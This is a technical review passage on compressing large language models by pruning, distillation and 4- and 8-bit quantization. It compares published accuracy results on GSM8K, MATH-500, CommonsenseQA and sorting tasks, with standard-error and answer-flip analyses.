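Wanda is closely related to SparseGPT, because *ε*<sub>m</sub> becomes the square of the Wanda score if the correlations between inputs are ignored. This simplification has little effect on perplexity at moderate sparsity. For LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity, Sun and colleagues measured a perplexity of 7.22 with SparseGPT and 7.26 with Wanda. Adjusting the remaining weights helps more when fewer are left. At 70% sparsity, adding such an update to Wanda lowered perplexity from 84.5 to 29.7, although both values are far too high for a useful model.

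Larger models tolerate pruning better. When SparseGPT removed half of the weights, perplexity rose from 27.7 to 36.9 in OPT-125M and from 12.5 to 13.5 in OPT-2.7B, but stayed at 9.3 in OPT-66B. Frantar and Alistarh suspect that large models have more weights than they need.

### What the zeros save on real hardware

Setting a weight to zero does not by itself save memory or computation. A zero in 16-bit format still takes up 16 bits, and a processor multiplies by it as it would by any other number. The savings depend on where the zeros are and whether the software and hardware can take advantage of them.

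In unstructured sparsity, the zeros can be anywhere. To save memory, the software has to store only the nonzero weights and record their positions. Frantar and Alistarh suggest a mask with one bit per weight, which for 16-bit weights at 50% sparsity gives

$$0.5 \times 16 + 1 = 9 \text{ bits per weight}.$$

A model with 14 billion weights would then take up 15.75 GB, more than the nominal 14 GB it needs with 8-bit weights and no pruning. Pruning can also be combined with quantization. At 50% sparsity with 4-bit weights, the same calculation gives 3 bits per weight. OPT-175B had a perplexity of 8.29 with this combination, compared with 8.68 with GPTQ at 3 bits, which takes up the same space.

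Saving time is harder. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and scattered zeros almost never fill a block. If each weight has a 50% chance of being zero, only one in 65,536 blocks of 16 weights is all zeros. Special software can skip individual zeros, but it has to look up the positions of the other weights, which takes time. With ordinary software, a model with 50% unstructured sparsity therefore needs as much memory and time as the original. Central processors can benefit more easily. In the DeepSparse program on an 18-core Intel processor, OPT-2.7B was 1.82 times as fast at 50% sparsity, close to the ideal factor of 2.

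Nvidia's graphics processors have supported a more regular pattern, 2:4 sparsity, since the Ampere generation. Two of every four consecutive weights must be zero, so the processor can skip a fixed number. Recording each surviving weight's position among the four takes 2 bits, which again brings the average to 9 bits per weight. The multiplications could in theory run twice as fast. Frantar and Alistarh measured speedups of 1.54 to 1.79 times for single layers of OPT-175B. Sun and colleagues measured a speedup of only 1.24 times for the whole of LLaMA-7B, with latency falling from 312 to 251 milliseconds.

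The 2:4 pattern also reduces accuracy, because three important weights can fall in the same group of four, and one of them must then be removed. LLaMA-7B pruned with Wanda had a perplexity of 11.53 under 2:4 sparsity, compared with 7.26 when the same number of zeros could be anywhere in each row of the weight matrix.

Structured pruning removes whole rows, columns, layers or attention heads (the parallel units that bring in information from earlier tokens). The result is an ordinary model with smaller matrices or fewer layers, so it uses less memory and runs faster on any hardware. But structured pruning also does the most damage, because each removed part contains useful weights along with useless ones. *A Token is Worth over 1,000 Tokens* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites LLM-Pruner, a method that removed half of Llama-7B and lowered its score from 63.25 to 48.98. Developers therefore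 usually retrain a model after structured pruning, often by distillation.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In ordinary training, a model reads a text and predicts each next token. The loss at each position is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Distillation replaces this single correct token with the teacher's probabilities for all tokens.

Both models compute a score *z* for every token in the vocabulary and turn the scores into probabilities:

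$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

The temperature *τ* is normally 1. A higher value makes the probabilities more even, so that the teacher's less likely tokens have more influence on the student. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over the *l* positions in the text:

$$L = \frac{1}{l} \sum_{k=1}^{l} \sum_i p^{\text{teacher}}_{k,i} \ln \frac{p^{\text{teacher}}_{k,i}}{p^{\text{student}}_{k,i}}.$$

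The distillation loss is zero only when the student and teacher assign the same probability to every token. For example, if the teacher gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss at this position is 0.7 ln 1.4 + 0.2 ln 0.67 + 0.1 ln 0.5 = 0.085. If the first token came next in the text, ordinary training would only teach the student to make that token more likely. The teacher's probabilities also show that the second token is twice as likely as the third. Llama-3.1 has 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, so the student gets far more information from each position.

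In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) tested how much distillation helps a pruned model. They cut a model from 15 billion weights to 4 billion, then compared retraining it by ordinary training and by distillation, using the same amount of computation for each. On MMLU, a four-option test of knowledge, the smaller model scored 24.6%, about chance level, after ordinary training and 37.8% after distillation.

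In a simpler method, the teacher generates text and the student trains on it as it would on any other text. The student gets less information per token, but this method doesn't require access to the teacher's probabilities, and the two models can have different vocabularies. Developers can also check the teacher's answers and remove the wrong ones before training.

### Students cut out of the teacher

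Muralidharan and colleagues at Nvidia made the Minitron models by combining structured pruning with distillation. They first ran 1,024 samples of text through the original model and measured the activations of every attention head, neuron and channel. They then cut the parts with the smallest activations out of the matrices and trained the pruned model as a student, with the original model as its teacher.

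Large cuts work better in two steps. Pruning the 15-billion-weight model to 8 billion weights, retraining it, and then pruning it to 4 billion gave a score of 42.5% on MMLU, compared with 37.8% when it was pruned straight to 4 billion.

Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, applied the procedure to Llama-3.1-8B. Nvidia did not have Meta's training data, and the original model was a poor teacher on Nvidia's own text. The researchers therefore first trained the teacher further on that text. They then made two students, both called Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B:

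- The width version keeps all 32 layers but makes them narrower. The number of activations that pass from layer to layer falls from 4,096 to 3,072, and the number inside each feed-forward block falls from 14,336 to 9,216.
- The depth version keeps the layers at full width but has only 16 of them. Sreenivas and colleagues removed a continuous block, because removing the 16 layers that seemed least important one by one left the model at chance level on a commonsense test.

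Both students have 4.5 billion weights, 56% of the original 8 billion, so the usual label "50% pruned" is approximate. They keep more than half partly because the table that turns tokens into numbers shrinks less than the layers or not at all. At 16 bits per weight, each takes up 9 GB, more than the nominal 8 GB of the unpruned model with 8-bit weights. The depth-pruned student ran 2.7 times as fast as the original and the width-pruned one 1.8 times as fast, probably because layers have to run one after another, while the work within a layer can run in parallel.

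*Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) uses structured pruning and distillation to compress a model for Polish, but public examples are rare. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) describes the depth-pruned version of Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B as the only known public model that combines heavy layer removal with large-scale distillation. Later results for this kind of compression therefore rest on very few models.

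Low-Rank Clone, the method of Hao and colleagues, does not choose which columns to keep. It computes each of the student's matrices from the teacher's:

$$W_{\text{student}} = W_{\text{teacher}}\,P.$$

*P* is a narrow matrix, so multiplying the teacher's matrix by it gives a matrix with fewer columns. Each new column is a weighted mixture of all the old ones. Pruning columns is the special case where each column of *P* has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. For example, pruning the earlier row of 0.31, −0.12, 0.07 and −0.48 to two columns by magnitude leaves 0.31 and −0.48. A mixture that adds half of the second weight to the first and half of the third to the fourth gives 0.25 and −0.445.

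During training, the teacher's weights stay fixed and almost all the learning happens in *P*. The loss has three parts: the divergence from the teacher's probabilities, the ordinary loss on the next token, and the squared difference between the internal activations of student and teacher. Adding the third part cut the time needed to reach the same quality by more than half. After training, the developers multiply out the matrices, and the student runs without the teacher. LRC-4B, the version in later comparisons, comes from Qwen2.5-7B.

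### Students trained on a reasoning model's solutions

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes six much smaller models, called DeepSeek-R1-Distill, that were trained on the larger model's solutions. The developers had an intermediate version of R1 generate several solutions to each problem in a large set. They kept only the correct solutions, and removed any that mixed languages or were hard to read.

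This produced about 600,000 reasoning samples, mostly in mathematics and programming. In one, the model reduces a problem to finding a whole number *n* for which *n*⁴ + 289 is a perfect square, rechecks its steps and gets 12. The developers added about 200,000 other samples, such as writing and factual questions, for a total of 804,745. The mathematics samples average about 6,100 tokens.

The students are existing Qwen and Llama models, not pieces cut out of R1. Alibaba and Meta had already trained them, and they have 1.5 to 70 billion weights. DeepSeek fine-tuned them on the samples, meaning it continued their training on this smaller set of text. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, started as Llama-3.1-8B and still has 8 billion weights, which makes it about 84 times smaller than R1.

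Minitron and Low-Rank Clone compress a model in the strict sense, because the student's weights come from the teacher. R1-Distill transfers a skill to a different model, whose accuracy also depends on its own earlier training, so a high score does not show that cutting down a teacher preserves reasoning. Von Rad and colleagues therefore exclude separately pretrained students from their distillation category. Elsewhere in the study, they use R1-Distill models as originals to compress. The same model can count as "distilled" in one comparison and as the full-precision baseline in another.

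### Data and compute

The original papers describe very different amounts of work.

| Method | Data | Reported compute |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 128 passages | 5.6 seconds to score the weights of LLaMA-65B, plus the time to run the passages through the model |
| SparseGPT | 128 passages, 262,144 tokens in total | About 4 hours on one A100 processor for OPT-175B |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | About 100 billion tokens to adapt the teacher, then 94 billion to train each student | 32 Nvidia DGX H100 servers |
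| Low-Rank Clone | 10 to 20 billion tokens | Eight H800 processors, at 84,000 tokens per second |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 804,745 samples, about 4.3 billion tokens, used two or three times | 5,000 processor-hours on H800s to create the samples |

SparseGPT and GPTQ need the same amount of calibration text and about the same time, so comparing them is fair in terms of resources. Minitron's student models trained on more than 350,000 times as much text. If they still reason worse than a quantized model, too little training is unlikely to be the reason.

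At the speed in the table, Low-Rank Clone takes about 33 hours to process 10 billion tokens, or 265 processor-hours. Hao and colleagues give the amount of data for LRC-4B as 18 billion tokens in one place and 10 billion in another.

For students that start from Llama-3.1-8B, a Minitron student needs roughly 14 to 21 times as much computation as the R1-Distill version. This estimate assumes that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token and running a teacher takes about two. One Minitron student then needs about 8.8 × 10²¹ operations, including the adaptation of its teacher, while fine-tuning the R1-Distill version needs 4 to 6 × 10²⁰. The R1-Distill figure excludes the creation of the samples, which all six students share, and the 142,000 processor-hours of further training that turned an existing DeepSeek model into R1 and its precursor, R1-Zero.

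Distillation still takes much less computation than training a small model from scratch. Meta used 15 trillion tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, about 77 times as many as Nvidia used to adapt the teacher and train one student. For a whole family of models, the reduction in computation is smaller because someone has to train the largest one first. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that training 15-billion-, 8-billion- and 4-billion-weight models from scratch takes 1.8 times as much computation as training only the largest and deriving the other two from it.

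## Accuracy of 8-bit and 4-bit models on arithmetic and commonsense tests

Rounding a model's weights to 8 bits usually leaves its scores on school arithmetic and commonsense questions unchanged. Rounding them to 4 bits lowers scores slightly in large models but substantially in small ones. The broadest evidence comes from *ThinkSLM* (Srivastava, Cao and Wang, 2025), which tested 72 models from six families, many of them quantized. Its final version concludes that quantization preserves reasoning ability. The detailed results support this conclusion for most of the larger models, with a few striking exceptions.

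### Setup of the ThinkSLM tests

Srivastava and colleagues downloaded quantized models that Alibaba and the compression company Neural Magic had published, so they tested files that people actually use. They ran each test three times and averaged the scores.

GPT-4 Turbo graded the GSM8K responses and GPT-4o graded the multiple-choice tests, because pattern-matching scripts had missed many correct answers. As a check, a graduate student graded 800 responses by hand, 100 from each of four tests for each of two models. The GPT graders agreed with the student on 97% to 100% of the responses in each group. On one CommonsenseQA question, GPT-4o accepted "get in line" when the right option was "stand in line". The graders also sometimes marked long, nonsensical responses as correct, which would favor damaged models.

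### Losses at 4 bits shrink as models grow

The Qwen2.5 models come in many sizes, which makes them useful for measuring the effect of size. The table gives accuracy in percent, with GPTQ as the quantization method.

| Qwen2.5 model | GSM8K, 16-bit | GSM8K, 8-bit | GSM8K, 4-bit | CommonsenseQA, 16-bit | CommonsenseQA, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 46.8 | 46.9 | 34.6 | 46.9 | 36.4 |
| 1.5B | 70.0 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 71.9 | 69.1 |
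| 3B | 84.7 | 85.2 | 81.8 | 76.3 | 72.0 |
| 7B | 91.8 | 91.8 | 90.6 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| 14B | 94.3 | 94.5 | 94.7 | 84.1 | 83.1 |
| 32B | 95.4 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

At 8 bits, no GSM8K score moved by more than half a point. The same was true on CommonsenseQA for the models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. At 4 bits, the smallest model lost 12 points on GSM8K, a quarter of its score. The loss shrank with each increase in model size and disappeared at 14 billion weights. With five worked examples in the prompt, the smallest model's score still fell at 4 bits, from 43.2% to 27.5%.

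Small models also gain the least from 4-bit weights, because the parts that stay at 16 bits make up a larger share of the model. The file of the 0.5-billion-weight model shrinks from 0.95 to 0.45 GB, while that of the 32-billion-weight model shrinks from 62 to 19 GB.

The Llama-3.1 models fit the same pattern. With W4A16, the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 83.5% to 82.2% on GSM8K and from 74.3% to 73.6% on CommonsenseQA. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at about 95.1% on GSM8K and fell from 83.7% to 82.8% on CommonsenseQA.

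### Which differences are larger than chance

A benchmark is a sample of all the problems its makers could have written, and another sample would give a slightly different score. For a model with accuracy *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, so the full-precision 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, at 91.8%, has a standard error of 0.76 points. For the difference between two scores, the errors combine:

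$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2}.$$

The standard error of the difference in accuracy between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of that model is 1.1 points. If the two versions were equally accurate, the measured difference would fall within 1.96 standard errors, or 2.2 points in either direction, about 95% of the time. The 1.1-point loss at 4 bits could easily be due to chance.

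| Qwen2.5 model | Change on GSM8K at 4 bits | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | −12.2 | ±3.7 |
| 1.5B | −5.1 | ±3.6 |
| 3B | −3.0 | ±2.8 |
| 7B | −1.1 | ±2.2 |
| 14B | +0.5 | ±1.7 |
| 32B | +0.3 | ±1.6 |

The losses in models with up to 3 billion weights are therefore probably real, but the small gains in the largest models are not evidence of improvement. On CommonsenseQA, which has 1,140 questions, only the losses in the models with 0.5 and 3 billion weights exceed the margin of error.

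These margins are wider than they need to be, because both versions answered the same problems. Only the problems that exactly one of them gets right contribute to the difference. If *d* is the share of such problems and the two scores are close, the standard error of the difference is about

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) calculated *d* from published answers of compressed models and their originals, and found a median of 7.7% for GSM8K. At that rate, the 95% margin is 1.5 points, which is still larger than the accuracy loss at 7 billion weights.

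Running the test three times does not solve the problem, because the questions stay the same. Srivastava and colleagues report spreads of under one point for all the GSM8K scores in the table, but these reflect only how much a model's score varies from run to run.

### Sorting numbers exposes larger losses

Srivastava and colleagues also asked the models to sort lists of random whole numbers, which the models could not have memorized in training. The lists had 8, 16 or 32 numbers, either all positive or a mix of positive and negative. A response counted as correct only if the whole list was right. Qwen2.5-7B, which had lost almost no accuracy on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, did much worse on sorting at 4 bits.

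| List | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 positive numbers | 94.3 | 94.0 | 80.7 |
| 8 mixed numbers | 90.0 | 92.0 | 15.0 |
| 16 positive numbers | 69.7 | 71.3 | 58.3 |
| 16 mixed numbers | 47.0 | 49.0 | 15.7 |
| 32 positive numbers | 39.3 | 41.3 | 31.7 |
| 32 mixed numbers | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.0 |

The 4-bit 7-billion-weight model's fall from 90% to 15% is far too large to be chance, but it is not typical of 4-bit models. On the same lists of eight mixed numbers, the 4-bit version of the much smaller 1.5-billion-weight model scored 46.7%, and the 14-billion-weight model lost no accuracy. The 7-billion-weight model did no better on 8 mixed numbers than on 16 at 4 bits. Occasional random slips should have made the longer lists harder, so it seems more likely that the model usually followed a wrong procedure, or wrote its answer in an unusual form, when negative numbers appeared.

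Elsewhere in the study, both a model and the grading script made mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B once removed all the minus signs from a list before sorting it. The grading script, which recognized 13 forms of answer, once mistook the unsorted list in a response for the model's answer. Srivastava and colleagues do not explain why the 7-billion-weight model collapsed, so the cause remains uncertain.

Models that seemed unaffected on other tests had smaller but more regular losses on the longest lists. On 32 mixed numbers, the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model fell from 38.7% to 26.0% at 4 bits, and Llama-3.1-70B fell from 88.0% to 76.3%. Each list gives a model 32 chances to make a mistake, so if errors were independent, a score of 88.0% would mean an error rate of 0.4% per number, and 76.3% would mean 0.8%. An increase that small would hardly show on GSM8K, whose problems take far fewer steps.

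Srivastava and colleagues also tested models on altered GSM8K problems and on finding mistakes in worked solutions. They conclude from these tests that quantized models keep their robustness. For example, Qwen2.5-32B scored 82.7% on the altered problems at full precision and 82.8% at 8 bits. But all the quantized models in these tests had 8-bit weights, so the results do not show whether 4-bit models are equally robust.

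### A large 4-bit model or a small 16-bit one

When memory is limited, people often have to choose between quantizing a large model and running a smaller one at full precision. On GSM8K, the larger 4-bit Qwen2.5 model scored higher than the smaller full-precision one at every size. The table gives each model's size on disk.

| 4-bit model | Size | GSM8K | Next smaller model at 16 bits | Size | GSM8K |
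|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 1.1 GB | 64.9 | 0.5B | 0.95 GB | 46.8 |
| 3B | 2.0 GB | 81.8 | 1.5B | 2.9 GB | 70.0 |
| 7B | 5.3 GB | 90.6 | 3B | 5.8 GB | 84.7 |
| 14B | 9.4 GB | 94.7 | 7B | 15 GB | 91.8 |
| 32B | 19 GB | 95.7 | 14B | 28 GB | 94.3 |

The 14-billion-weight model at 4 bits takes up 37% less space than the 7-billion-weight model at 16 bits. It scored 3 points higher on GSM8K, about the same on CommonsenseQA (83.1% and 82.7%), and an average of 12 points higher on sorting. It should also generate text faster for a single user because there are fewer bytes to fetch.

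Srivastava and colleagues report a larger memory saving of about two-thirds, with the 4-bit model using 10.65 GB of graphics memory and the 16-bit model using 30.05 GB. But 30 GB is twice the size of the 7-billion-weight model's file, probably because the software loaded the 16-bit model's weights at 32 bits each, which doubled the memory without improving the model. The sizes on disk give a fairer comparison.

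The more accurate model depends on the task. The 4-bit 7-billion-weight model takes up slightly less space than the 16-bit 3-billion-weight model and scored 6 points higher on both GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. On lists of eight mixed numbers, however, the 4-bit model scored 15.0%, while the 16-bit model scored 75.3%.

### Llama models from 1 to 405 billion weights

*Exploring the Trade-Offs* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of model sizes and compared several quantization methods on 13 datasets. The researchers graded most of the tests with lm-evaluation-harness. The table gives their GSM8K results in percent. FP8 and SmoothQuant use 8 bits for weights and activations, while AWQ and GPTQ use 4-bit weights.

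| Model | 16-bit | FP8 | SmoothQuant | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 34.0 | 33.1 | 18.0 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.5 | 63.3 | 63.8 | 61.4 | 60.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7 | 74.8 | 76.1 | 73.4 | 72.3 or 70.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.7 | 88.3 | 88.6 | 90.8 | 89.5 or 89.8 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 94.8 | 95.4 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 94.2 |

The smallest model again lost the most at 4 bits. With GPTQ, Llama-3.2-1B lost three-quarters of its GSM8K score. On HellaSwag, where it only had to pick a continuation, its score fell from 59.6% to 43.1%. The 70-billion-weight model lost about half a percentage point on HellaSwag with either 4-bit method.

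The two GPTQ scores for the 8- and 70-billion-weight models come from two different GPTQ programs. Lee and colleagues used a third program for the two smallest models, so the GPTQ column does not isolate the effect of model size. But AWQ also cut the smallest model's score by almost half, so the choice of program is unlikely to explain the whole loss.

Lee and colleagues conclude that AWQ usually does better than GPTQ. The 10-point gap on the smallest model supports this, but most of the other gaps on GSM8K are too small to rank the methods. AWQ appeared to improve Llama-3.1-70B by 2.1 points, but it lowered the score of Llama-3.3-70B, a later model of the same size, by 2.7 points, from 90.8% to 88.2%. These small changes in opposite directions look more like noise than an effect of quantization.

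The study also found that the hardest tests do not always show the largest losses in points, partly because models that score low at full precision have few points to lose. Llama-3.2-1B solved 4.2% of level 5 MATH problems at full precision and 0.3% after GPTQ. This drop of 3.9 points is much smaller than the 25-point drop on GSM8K, but it removed 93% of the model's score. For the 3-billion-weight model, GPTQ removed 28% of the score on level 5 problems but only 7% on GSM8K.

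### Unexpected failures

Both studies contain poor results at 8 bits. Srivastava and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations scored 92.9% on GSM8K, 2.2 points below full precision, and 80.0% on CommonsenseQA, 3.7 points below. When they graded CommonsenseQA with lm-evaluation-harness, the 8-bit model scored 12 points below full precision, while the 4-bit version lost only one point.

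Lee and colleagues quantized the same model to the same setting with software from Neural Magic, which had published the version Srivastava and colleagues tested. The model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 75.5% to 66.7%, again a larger drop than with 4-bit weights. Rounding alone is unlikely to be the cause, because an 8-bit grid is much finer than a 4-bit one. A fault in the software or its settings would better explain both results.

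SmoothQuant lowered the 405-billion-weight model's score on MMLU, the four-option test of knowledge, from 84.0% to 73.3%, and its score on a harder version from 60.0% to 18.2%. With FP8, which also uses 8 bits, both scores stayed about the same or rose. Anyone who downloads a quantized model, even an 8-bit one, therefore has reason to test that particular file.

Sometimes the testing software causes the low score instead. The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-14B scored 94.7% on GSM8K when GPT-4 Turbo graded it, but about 1% in lm-evaluation-harness. In the same program, it scored at about chance level on ARC Challenge. That test compares the probabilities of the options, so an unusual answer format cannot be the reason, and the program probably did not load or run the model correctly. In a smaller experiment, Singh raised a full-precision model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the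 rule for finding the final answer in its responses. Quantization almost never changes a score that much.

### Equal scores can hide changed answers

Two models with the same score can be right on different questions. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call answers "flips" if they change from right to wrong or wrong to right after compression. They tested six quantization settings on seven tests, mostly multiple choice. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of full precision, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations caused almost no flips. On GSM8K, 12% to 30% of answers flipped with bitsandbytes, another widely used program, at 8 and 4 bits.

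Rounding errors correct nearly as many answers as they spoil. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin in probability between a model's top two options. When the margin is small, a slight change in the probabilities can reverse the options' order. On MMLU, Llama-2-70B's average margin was 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. Rounding to 4 bits changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

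Suppose such a model gets 630 of 1,000 four-option questions right. About 32 right answers become wrong, and about 49 wrong answers change to another option. If a third of those 49 change to the right option, 16 become correct. Accuracy then falls by 1.6 points, although 48 answers have flipped between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues found that more than a third usually change to the right option, because the remaining options are not equally likely, so the net loss is even smaller. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) also finds that the number of flips depends on how many questions have nearly tied answers.

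Flips are common in published results too. Singh compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 cases, each pairing two models on one test. The median share of flipped answers was 12%, about five times the median change in accuracy. The two scores were identical in 145 cases, but some answers had flipped in 128 of those. The newer quantized models, Neural Magic's versions of Llama-3.1, flipped about a third as many answers as older ones made by volunteers, and their accuracy changed about a third as much.

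Differences between quantization methods can be equally misleading. Singh quantized Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits with GPTQ and AWQ, using the same calibration data for both, and tested the results on 1,000 GSM8K problems. GPTQ scored 74.3% and AWQ 73.7%, but the GPTQ model solved 91 problems that the AWQ model missed, and the AWQ model solved 85 that the GPTQ model missed. Singh repeated the comparison with other calibration samples and other combinations of models and tests. Changing the calibration sample changed which method scored higher in five of eight combinations.

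Flips in both directions do no harm if the benchmark closely matches the task and only the share of correct answers counts. They matter more to someone who has already checked a model's answers and wants a smaller version that gives the same ones. Flips can also indicate damage that the benchmark does not measure. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade open-ended conversations with Llama-2-70B on a ten-point scale, and the average grade fell from 7.4 at full precision to 6.8 with 4-bit GPTQ. For smaller models, the grades sometimes rose after quantization, which the researchers attribute to noise in the grading.

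Flips also determine how many questions it takes to show that a quantized model is as good as the original. Singh calculates the number needed to confirm that two scores differ by less than a margin *m*:

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \, d}{m^2}.$$

The two constants set the risk of wrongly declaring the models equivalent at 5% and the chance of confirming a true equivalence at 80%. With a typical flip rate for GSM8K, a margin of 2 points requires 1,184 problems, slightly fewer than the test set contains. A margin of 1 point would require about 4,700. GSM8K can therefore show that a 4-bit model is within 2 points of the original, but it is too small to show that quantization lowers accuracy by less than 1 point. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model is as good as its original, and none came with a limit, set in advance, on how large a difference would count as negligible.

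## Quantized, pruned and distilled models compared on the same tests

Von Rad and colleagues compared quantized versions of Llama-3.1-8B with pruned and distilled ones. The quantized versions kept 93% to 95% of the original's GSM8K score, while the pruned and distilled versions kept between 6% and 67%. Srivastava and colleagues also found much larger losses in pruned models than in quantized ones. But most of their pruned models had also been trained differently from the originals, and none of their models shows the effect of distillation alone.

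### Methods and scoring in UniComp

Von Rad and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for their main tests, both in instruction-tuned versions. Developers train such versions to answer requests, whereas a base model has only learned to continue a text. The study covers seven compression methods:

- GPTQ and AWQ, with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations.
- SmoothQuant, with 8 bits for both.
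- Wanda and SparseGPT, which removed half the weights. The zeros could be anywhere in one version and followed the 2:4 pattern in another.
- Minitron, in its depth and width versions, both cut out of Llama-3.1-8B.
- Low-Rank Clone, in the form of LRC-4B, a student made from Qwen2.5-7B with 43% fewer weights.

The researchers quantized and pruned the models themselves, with default settings and no retraining. For distillation, they downloaded published student models. On the reasoning tests, each model received four or five worked examples and then generated a chain of thought, using the most probable token at each step.

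The study sums up reasoning in one number, the average share of the original's score that a compressed model keeps on GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond:

$$S_R = \frac{100}{3} \sum_{i=1}^{3} \frac{\text{compressed model's accuracy on test } i}{\text{original's accuracy on test } i}.$$

The accuracies on each test are more informative than *S*<sub>R</sub>, which overstates how much reasoning ability badly damaged models retain. Guessing on GPQA-Diamond already counts as 75% retention for Llama-3.1-8B, so a model that solved nothing on the other two tests would still get an *S*<sub>R</sub> of 25. The two Llama models with 2:4 sparsity got 30 and 31, although they solved less than 10% of GSM8K and less than 4% of MATH-500. Without GPQA-Diamond, their average would be about 10.

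### Results for Llama-3.1-8B

The table gives accuracy in percent. MMLU is the four-option test of knowledge.

| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HellaSwag | ARC Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.8 | 30.2 | 79.1 | 53.5 | 61.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 73.3 | 22.0 | 79.2 | 53.2 | 61.2 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 71.6 | 19.8 | 79.1 | 53.4 | 61.4 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 73.1 | 24.0 | 75.4 | 52.8 | 58.8 |
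| Minitron-Width | 51.6 | 12.4 | 74.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Minitron-Depth | 30.0 | 5.6 | 69.5 | 45.7 | 60.9 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 36.9 | 8.4 | 71.7 | 42.2 | 48.3 |
| Wanda, 50% | 19.5 | 7.6 | 68.2 | 45.0 | 40.6 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 9.3 | 2.4 | 56.0 | 33.9 | 28.3 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 47.9 | 28.8 | 27.6 |

On GSM8K, the worst quantized model scored 20 points higher than the best pruned or distilled model. This gap is too large to be due to chance, since the 95% margin for two scores in this range is less than 4 points. The quantized models scored 3.5 to 5.2 points below the original, slightly more than the margin, but their scores are too close together to rank them. Lee and colleagues measured almost the same accuracy for this model with both 4-bit methods, so the result does not depend on one laboratory's setup.

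A newer Llama model pruned with SparseGPT solved almost twice as many GSM8K problems as one pruned to the same sparsity with Wanda, although the two methods had produced similar perplexity on the older LLaMA-7B. Unlike Wanda, SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights, which may matter much more for solving problems step by step than for predicting ordinary text. The difference between the two Llama generations could also explain some of the discrepancy.

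The two Minitron students have almost the same number of weights and went through the same distillation, but the depth-pruned student, which has fewer layers, scored 22 points lower on GSM8K than the width-pruned one. Von Rad and colleagues tried removing layers from different positions and attribute the loss to how many layers were removed rather than which ones. On MMLU, however, the depth-pruned student scored 3 points higher than the width-pruned one and only half a point below the original model.

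Part of the students' loss may come from missing instruction training rather than their smaller size. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, they scored 12.7% and 14.0%, less than half of the original's 28.3%. Models with half their weights pruned at random positions scored 20.7% and 25.0%, and LRC-4B kept 91% of its teacher's score. Students that never received the original's instruction training would show this pattern, and some of their lost GSM8K points would then come from the missing training rather than the removed weights. The pruned and quantized models do not have this problem because the researchers made them directly from the instruction-tuned original.

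### Smaller losses on HellaSwag and ARC

The pruned and distilled Llama models lost much less on HellaSwag and ARC than on GSM8K. GPTQ and AWQ lost almost nothing on the two multiple-choice tests, but SmoothQuant lost just under 4 points on both HellaSwag and GSM8K. Wanda at 50% sparsity kept 86% of the original model's HellaSwag score but only 25% of its GSM8K score. Some of this difference comes from guessing, which earns an average of 25 points on four-option questions. Subtracting those points from the original and pruned models' scores lowers Wanda's retention to 80% on HellaSwag and 70% on ARC Challenge, still far above the 25% on GSM8K.

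Von Rad and colleagues' conclusion that compression largely preserves factual knowledge is too strong for the pruned Llama models, though it fits the Minitron students better. On MMLU, the main test of knowledge, the Wanda model kept only 43% of the original's lead over guessing, and both 2:4 models scored within about 3 points of chance. Wanda's overall knowledge score is 83.7 out of 100, but this averages raw retention across a set that includes HellaSwag and other commonsense tests.

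### Quantization losses on MATH-500

Quantization hurt accuracy more on the harder competition problems of MATH-500. 4-bit GPTQ cut the score by about a third, from 30.2% to 19.8%, and 4-bit AWQ cut it to 22.0%. Even 8-bit SmoothQuant lowered it by 6 points. The 95% margin is about 5.5 points, so the 4-bit losses are very probably real and the 8-bit loss probably is too.

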